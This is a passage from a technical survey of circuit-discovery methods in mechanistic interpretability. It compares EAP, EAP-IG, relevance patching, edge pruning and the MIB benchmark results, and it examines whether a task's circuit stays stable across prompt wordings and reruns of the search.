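A flat slope at the clean prompt is less of a problem if we also measure slopes elsewhere. Integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input affects a network's output, averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. If *z* and *z*′ now stand for all the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

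score(*u*, *v*) = (*z*′_u − *z*_u) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂L(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′))/∂(input of *v*), summed over *k* = 1 to *m*.

The formula is ordinary EAP when *m* = 1. With *m* = 5, the model runs on blends that contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt. In the sigmoid example, the five inputs are −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6, and the sigmoid's average slope at these points is 0.0973. Multiplying this by −8 gives −0.779, 89% of the true effect.

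The accuracy of the approximation depends on where we measure the slopes. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) measures them at the middle of each fifth of the line instead of at its end, which takes no extra computation. The error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

| Estimate for the sigmoid example | Inputs at which we take the slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | none | −0.878 |
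| Attribution patching | 6 | −0.020 |
| Average of the two ends | −2, 6 | −0.430 |
| Five steps, EAP-IG | −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4, 6 | −0.779 |
| Five steps, midpoints | −1.2, 0.4, 2, 3.6, 5.2 | −0.887 |

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean prompt, so the slope is not zero.

Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues tried step counts from 2 to 50 and found that three were enough. With two steps, the greater-than circuit was unfaithful. They used five to leave a margin, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

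### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patches by the faithfulness of the circuits each method produced. They scored all edges with each method, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if necessary. Starting from the logits, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the existing circuit. They then ran each circuit with all edges outside it corrupted and calculated its normalised faithfulness, which is 1 for a perfect match with the full model.

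| Task | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | the Mary and John sentence, with a bottle of milk as the gift | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6; real patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | The nurse said that | both gradient methods were somewhat worse than real patching up to 500 edges, but passed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
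| Capital and country | Tirana, the capital of | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG did not |
| Categories | diamonds, and other | with 2,000 edges, EAP got about halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. EAP failed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where it scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. Many heads in its circuits had no incoming edges, so the researchers had to remove those heads, which left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

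The gain on greater-than was much smaller, and real patching had no clear advantage there either. IOI is the most important exception to EAP-IG's success, since averaging over five steps didn't close the gap with real patching. The gap appeared with logit difference but not with KL divergence.

A high faithfulness score can also be misleading. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced more faithful circuits than real patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, as the naive IOI circuit does.

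They repeated the experiments in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B but left out real patching because it took too much compute. Wherever EAP and EAP-IG differed noticeably, EAP-IG was again more faithful.

### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues found little evidence that these results arise because EAP-IG estimates the effects of patches more accurately. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and any difference between the two was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with real patching, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to that of real patching. EAP-IG agreed better with real patching only on roughly the 50 most important edges, and those edges seem to determine whether a circuit works.

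EAP-IG may not estimate patching effects accurately, even with infinitely many steps. In the sigmoid example, only one input changes, so the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows. In a language model, blending the two prompts changes every activation at once, whereas patching an edge changes one directly and affects only those downstream of it. EAP-IG therefore averages slopes measured under different conditions from those in patching.

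Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler method, averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts with no blends in between. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. For the sigmoid, this average gives −0.430, which is less than half the true effect but still large enough to keep the unit near the top of a ranking. Much of EAP-IG's benefit may come from avoiding near-zero scores for edges that matter.

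In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued that EAP-IG still takes too many of its steps where the gradient is close to zero. For one edge in the IOI task, this was true along the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's straight line. EAP-GP replaces the line with a path that depends on the model. At each step, it moves in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to the corrupted one. EAP-GP's circuits were up to 17.7% more faithful on individual tasks in GPT-2 models.

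EAP-GP is a reasonable way to avoid flat regions, but its scores are harder to interpret. It still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, even though the path may not be straight. When it isn't, the score is not a true integral along the path, so EAP-GP has to be justified by the circuits it finds.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps attribution patching's three passes but replaces the gradient with a term from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes credit for an output backwards through a network using a rule for each type of layer. Linear layers keep their usual gradients. RelP treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, a fix that Nanda had also recommended for large activations.

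GPT-2's MLP neurons apply the function GELU(*x*) = *x* · Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GELU is lowest near *x* = −0.75, where its slope is almost zero. If the other prompt raises *x* from −0.75 to 1, the output rises by 1.01, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.001. RelP's rule for MLP neurons holds Φ fixed at its current value, 0.227, and predicts 0.227 × 1.75 = 0.40. This is still too low, but the neuron no longer appears irrelevant.

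Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names trade places. The table gives each method's correlation with real patching for four of their eight models.

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
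| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The GPT-2 small figures support Nanda's original observation that attribution patching works well for attention and badly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream. RelP largely fixes the MLP problem but is slightly worse than attribution patching on attention outputs in GPT-2 small. Both methods are much less reliable in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size.

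When learned features were the components, RelP produced circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP's main practical drawback is that researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture. For example, models such as Qwen and Gemma need an extra rule that GPT-2 doesn't, because their MLP layers multiply two signals together.

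### Adding the curvature

Attribution patching drops the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, so another remedy is to restore it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate ½ (*a*′ − *a*)ᵀ H (*a*′ − *a*) with one extra backward pass, without storing the full Hessian H. They argue that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

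Adding the second-order term can also make the estimate worse. If we run the sigmoid example in the opposite direction, from −2 to 6, the true effect is 0.878 and the slope alone predicts 0.840. The curve bends upwards at −2, so the second-order term raises the prediction to 3.40. To reduce this error, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. Five steps give 0.907 here.

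They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
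| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The single step overshot badly on IOI in Pythia-410M, much as it does for the sigmoid. Even five steps hardly improved the results for factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, so the correction doesn't work in every case. The greater-than results come from prompts corrupted with a random token rather than by changing the start year to 01.

Head 4.11, one of the Previous Token Heads in the IOI circuit, ranked seventh by true effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th, a correction that can change the resulting circuit.

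To save computation, Zhang and Wang apply the correction only where the second-order term is large compared with the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and about two-thirds of those were false alarms. They did not include AtP* or RelP in the comparison, so it is unclear which of these corrections works best for the same amount of computation.

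### Learning from a few real patches

Researchers can also use real patches to correct the estimates they don't have time to check. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate outside the sample. If the true effects in the sample are typically 0.03 lower than their estimates, Guided-AP lowers the unchecked estimates by 0.03. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

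With 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computation only on the neurons with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts of the same task. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and they were the same ones on new prompts. Measuring each component's usual error on a few prompts and subtracting it later cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task. The researchers project that within a few thousand prompts, this would save more computation than the initial measurements used.

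Guided-AP estimates the effect of patching each component alone. Its developers point out that low error on these individual effects doesn't imply that the top-ranked components will form a faithful circuit when all the others are corrupted together.

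## Which circuit-finding methods work best?

Researchers first compared methods by how well their results matched circuits found by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC this way, and Syed and colleagues did the same for EAP. But hand-found circuits contain mistakes, and a method can recover most of the right parts and still produce a circuit that fails at the task.

### Overlap and faithfulness

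Hanna and colleagues examined this problem in the paper that introduced EAP-IG. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on the other eight tasks. They compared the results with the circuits' node overlap, which is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

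Overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, mostly because of pairs with very low or very high overlap. In the middle range, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Two variants of the greater-than task, one with prices and one with lists of years, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task.

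Part of the explanation is that the category circuit is much larger. If a circuit of 60 nodes lies inside one of 100, their overlap is 0.6 in both directions, but only the larger circuit contains all of the other's nodes. Which parts overlap also matters, because the overlap score counts every edge equally, even the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is often essential.

### Language models that know the answer

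Published circuits are an even worse standard for a newer kind of tool, in which a language model plans experiments and explains what each part of a circuit does, because the model may recall the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit studies. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the classes of heads, with layer and head numbers. The list was close to correct, but it wrongly put heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the Duplicate Token Heads. Head 1.4 isn't in the circuit, and 2.2 is a Previous Token Head. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones, also recalled the circuit.

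The agent was not relying on memory alone. When Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled values, its accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled values exceeded 70% of the mixture. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern. Since memory can't be ruled out, IOI can't serve as a blind test of an automated interpreter. This doesn't affect comparisons among ACDC, EAP and similar methods, because those methods only measure the model under study.

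### A shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods by faithfulness on the same prompts, models and ablations. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark leaves out tasks that a model does badly, so it tests GPT-2 small only on IOI. A private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which makes it harder to tune a method to particular prompts.

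Each method ranks all the edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model. If *f*(*k*) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction *k* of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, for *k* from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The following invented example uses four circuit sizes and joins the points with straight lines, as the benchmark does.

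| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For method A, the CPR is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.14. Method A scores better on CPR because its circuits do the task more strongly than the full model does, probably by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Method B scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore select the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and the largest absolute scores for CMD. Selecting by absolute score keeps components like the Negative Name Movers.

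CMD is the more relevant score for anyone who wants to explain a model, but both scores give little weight to small circuits. In both integrals, circuits with more than 50% of the edges take up half of the range of *k*, while circuits with less than 2% take up a fiftieth. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03. That looks excellent, but 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small is more than 1,600 edges, and Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1% to 2%.

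### What the benchmark found

Three combinations of model and task were small enough for every type of method.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, multiple choice | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
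| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mask learning (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

Random edges in GPT-2 score the same as a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model. EAP's CPR for IOI in Qwen is no better than these scores.

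EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two prompts, did best on average. It also ran on the larger models, with a CMD of 0.01 for IOI and 0.22 for the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP did slightly better on the science questions, at 0.18. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations one layer at a time matched or beat the standard version's CMD on IOI, but it takes longer because the number of runs grows with the number of layers.

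The information flow routes method does not intervene on the model. It scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's total input, so an edge that contributes a lot to that input scores highly even if it has no effect on the answer. The method usually beat random selection, but not for IOI in Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1.

Actually patching every edge did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this method because it takes so long, which may account for some of the gap. They also point out that patching measures the effect of each edge alone, while testing a circuit requires ablating thousands of edges at once. Backup heads are an obvious case where the combined effect differs from the individual effects.

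The benchmark includes one small transformer, with six layers of four heads, that its developers trained to perform IOI using a circuit they had chosen in advance. Because the circuit is known, each method's ranking of edges can be checked directly, using the area under the ROC curve. The layer-by-layer variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81, UGS 0.74, EAP 0.73, and standard EAP-IG and information flow routes 0.71. Patching every edge scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores, which means that it usually ranked the circuit's edges below irrelevant ones. The method with the best faithfulness overall was therefore not the best at recovering this circuit, although one small model is weak evidence for a general ranking.

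Scoring edges with values from corrupted prompts also worked much better than using means. For IOI in GPT-2, EAP's CMD was 0.03 with corrupted-prompt values and 0.29 with means. This doesn't show that means are worse in general, because the benchmark tests every circuit with values from corrupted prompts. Methods that score whole nodes did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

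### Learning a mask over edges

Mask learning deals with combinations of edges by choosing them together. Subnetwork Probing, one of the methods that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, learns a mask for each component. Edge pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues developed, learns one for each edge. The input to component *i* becomes

input(*i*) = Σ [*z*(*j*, *i*) · *y*(*j*) + (1 − *z*(*j*, *i*)) · *y*′(*j*)], summed over earlier components *j*,

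where *y*(*j*) is the component's current output, *y*′(*j*) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and *z*(*j*, *i*) is the mask. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and 0 corrupts it.

Like Subnetwork Probing, Bhaskar and colleagues' method uses gradient descent to balance closeness to the full model against the size of the circuit. They draw each edge's mask from a distribution that often produces exactly 0 or 1, so most edges are clearly in or out before the final rounding. They also give each component a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these extra masks, training tended to stall while the circuit was still large.

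The comparison on IOI with many templates used circuits of the same size, about 3.4% of the edges, and measured KL divergence on prompts not used in the search. With 200 prompts, edge pruning had a divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge pruning took 46 minutes on one H100 GPU, while EAP took 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts, edge pruning took only 51 minutes, because the number of training steps was the same, and its divergence fell to 0.20. EAP took almost three and a half hours, and its divergence did not improve.

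Edge pruning also recovered the correct circuits in both Tracr programs. Its developers also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, using the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the total, got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. However, the circuit's answers matched the model's on only 90% of prompts, so each got some prompts right that the other got wrong.

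The main drawback is high memory use. Each component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. CodeLlama-13B required 32 H100 GPUs. UGS (uniform gradient sampling), the mask-learning method in the benchmark, also needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has for the larger models.

### The 2025 shared task

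The BlackboxNLP workshop, an annual meeting on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used.

An ensemble achieved the highest CPR scores. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged each edge's scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the private test set, the ensemble's CPR averaged 1.83 over the three combinations in the table above, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG. Both had an average CMD of 0.03.

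Mondorf and colleagues suggest that different methods are biased towards different components, so averaging them evens out their errors. Their results suggest that edge pruning is particularly important. Averaging only the three gradient methods left the average CPR at 1.59, while the edge pruning step alone raised it to 1.75. The three gradient methods probably make many of the same mistakes, and edge pruning makes different ones because it tests edges in combination.

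The second team (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to choose edges from them. They recalculated the scores on ten random samples of the data. For IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. Discarding unstable edges raised CPR on all six combinations they tried, probably because CPR depends on choosing edges that help, and an edge whose sign changes with the sample is less likely to help.

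Arad and colleagues suggest that filtering makes circuits behave more like the full model, but their own validation results contradict this for two of the three models. With filtering, CMD rose from 0.041 to 0.097 for IOI in GPT-2 and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen. It fell for Gemma-2 on IOI and multiple choice. An edge may have an unstable sign because it helps on some prompts and hurts on others. In that case the model does use the edge, so a faithful circuit should keep it.

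For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. They also replaced the usual greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The total scores rose a lot, but faithfulness hardly changed. For IOI in GPT-2, CMD on the public test set went from 0.0308 to 0.0294. They take this as a sign that the edge scores are the weak point, which seems right, because a better search can't help much if the scores are wrong.

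In *IPE*, the third team (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scored whole paths from input to output. Their search starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only while the path's effect stays above a threshold. It did very well for IOI in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, but in Qwen the scores were 0.35 and 0.57. Qwen has more layers and therefore far more paths, and the team suspects their search covered too few of them.

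### Positions, reuse and proof

Most of these methods keep or discard an edge at all token positions together, although each head in the IOI circuit matters at only one position. If an edge helps at one position and hurts equally at another, its scores can cancel and the method may discard it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends EAP to score positions separately. Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the method first divides them into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "place". A language model can write the labels. The resulting circuits are smaller for the same faithfulness, but the method requires a larger graph and labelled spans.

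*MechRL* tries to make the search reusable by training a policy with reinforcement learning on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it removes a batch of up to 30 edges, removes all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stops. The reward favors small circuits and includes a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. On tasks outside its training, such as completing acronyms, the trained policy found circuits with a faithfulness of 0.83 or more.

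The policy doesn't yet save any computation overall. Here are the smallest circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG that reached a faithfulness of 0.9, next to the circuits the policy returned.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | *MechRL* policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges, 11,918 passes | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 passes |
| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 passes | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 passes |

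ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of ten tasks. Training the pruning policy took about 600,000 forward passes. Adapting it to a new task took another 40,000, which is more than running ACDC on that task takes. For now, the policy mainly shows that some skill at pruning carries over from one task to another.

All the scores so far are averages over test prompts, so a circuit that scores well may still fail on a new prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses neural-network verifiers, programs that prove bounds on a network's output for every input in a continuous region. They can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout that region, or that it still agrees when the replacement values vary within set limits. The experiments use small image classifiers, because the time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with the number of nonlinear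 units. The method is also harder to apply to language, because most points between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" correspond to no word, whereas a region around an image contains similar images.

### Choosing a method for a budget

EAP-IG is the sensible default for a researcher who has only a few minutes of GPU time or is studying a model with several billion parameters. Running it with five steps on 200 prompts should take under two minutes for GPT-2 small, judging by Bhaskar and colleagues' timing of EAP. The researcher should score edges with the same kind of replacement value that the final test will use, then test the resulting circuits at several sizes. If a circuit of 100 edges is already faithful, as on the greater-than task, a slower search can add little.

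For IOI, using more compute is worthwhile. With about an hour on one GPU, edge pruning is probably the best choice for a model the size of GPT-2 small, especially if the prompts are varied. Starting it from EAP-IG's scores takes almost no extra compute. Given several hours, ACDC can produce a very small circuit, and running it on a graph that EAP has already thinned saves much of that time. Patching every edge separately is hard to justify for building a circuit, but it is still useful for checking the few edges an explanation depends on.

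On larger models, mask learning may run out of memory before it becomes too slow. A researcher with one GPU is then better off averaging EAP-IG's scores over more prompts and checking the highest-scoring edges by actually patching them. Whichever method they use, researchers should test the circuit on new prompts and report faithfulness at the circuit size they intend to study, since a good CPR or CMD can come almost entirely from circuits too large to interpret.

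## Does a task have one circuit or many?

The search methods compared so far return one circuit per task, but the model may have more than one. GPT-2 might handle differently worded prompts in different ways, in which case it has more than one way of doing the task. A search might also return different edges when a researcher reruns it on a fresh sample of the same prompts, but it may just need more data. Even with unlimited data, several circuits might explain the behaviour equally well.

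### When both names appear twice

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on IOI sentences when the recipient's name also appears twice, but they didn't run the isolated circuit on those sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit on variants that repeat the recipient's name, with 200 prompts for each. One variant adds a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary was happy", before John hands over the drink. Another adds two, so that "Mary" appears three times. Because both names are repeated, a circuit that simply discarded repeated names would have no name left to output.

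| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | IOI circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit beats the model here because of how researchers test it. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the Duplicate Token Heads but none from the second "Mary", because ordinary IOI sentences have no second "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, so the heads receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second mention of each name, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking" and stress that the full model doesn't work this way.

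They then restored the missing connections. The original circuit had 110 edges, and adding ten from the second "Mary" lowered its logit difference to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three mentions, adding 20 edges gave a logit difference that was 79% of the model's. The new circuits contain all 26 original heads, partly because the researchers started from the old circuit. But when they repeated the path patching on the new prompts, it again identified the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads.

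GPT-2 therefore seems to reuse the same heads, but "discard the repeated name" is too simple a description of what they do. The model chooses between two repeated names, and their order affects its choice. It does better when "Mary" comes first, and Previous Token Head 2.2 attends much more to whichever name comes first. This only partly explains how the model chooses.

### Testing circuits on other wordings

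*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a broader test on 32 variants of four tasks. For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured the resulting circuit's normalised faithfulness on 200 new prompts. They then ran the circuit on other variants of the same task and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuits found on those variants. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit scored lower by more than chance differences between samples of test prompts would explain.

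In a comparison of 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts in 43 pairs. Transfer succeeded in only one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in seven. None of GPT-2 small's seven IOI pairs transferred both ways.

The table gives some of the GPT-2 results. In "recipient first" prompts, Mary comes before John in the opening pair, and John is the giver. "Giver first" prompts reverse the opening pair. The passive prompts end with "John was given drink by". In the three-person prompts, two people give something to the third, and the letter prompts replace names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The researchers repeated the search on 200 prompts by patching every edge directly.

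| Circuit from | Tested on | EAP-IG: transferred circuit | EAP-IG: test variant's own circuit | Direct patching: transferred circuit | Direct patching: test variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | Giver first | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Giver first | Recipient first | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Recipient first | Passive | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Passive | Recipient first | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
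| Two people | Three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Three people | Two people | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Names | Letters | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Letters | Names | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

Some of the EAP-IG failures probably reflect a poor search. On passive prompts, the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 and the circuit found from passive prompts scored only 0.52, so EAP-IG had missed a much better circuit of the same size. The margin for chance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the different circuits that EAP-IG might have found from another 600 prompts.

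Direct patching gives stronger evidence. With this method, the recipient-first circuit still did badly on giver-first prompts, although the giver-first circuit worked on recipient-first prompts. The passive circuit scored 0.98 on giver-first prompts, so the order of the names probably matters more than the passive voice. The three-person results are harder to interpret because GPT-2 gets only 61% of those prompts right.

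Switching between names and letters caused failures in both directions, with both methods in GPT-2 and with EAP-IG in the two larger models. This is the best evidence in the study that IOI has more than one mechanism. However, the letter prompts differ in more than vocabulary because they end with the word "Person". Induction heads could attend to the letters that followed that word earlier in the sentence, a shortcut that ordinary IOI sentences don't offer.

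The number of edges two circuits share is a poor guide to whether they can replace each other. The researchers measured edge overlap with the Jaccard index, which Hanna and colleagues calculated for nodes. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58, compared with 0.03 for random circuits.

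High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. In GPT-2, the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on continuing a repeated list of names, and the circuit for the list task scored −0.47 on IOI. A circuit found using an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.63 on both tasks. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two circuits.

One proposal is to group prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. Grouping them this way separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

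In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' edges. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. IOI and greater-than also gave template-dependent circuits, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, since a task can have endless templates.

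That claim goes further than their evidence, which is mainly about how many edges the circuits share. They do give one example in which a circuit from one prompt was patched on another to encourage a plural verb and encouraged a singular verb instead, but one example can't show how often this happens.

### Running the search again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary when the task stays the same. They used bootstrapping to make 100 new datasets, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They ran the whole search on each one and compared every pair of circuits. In separate experiments, they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

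| Average Jaccard index | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| All models and tasks tested | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

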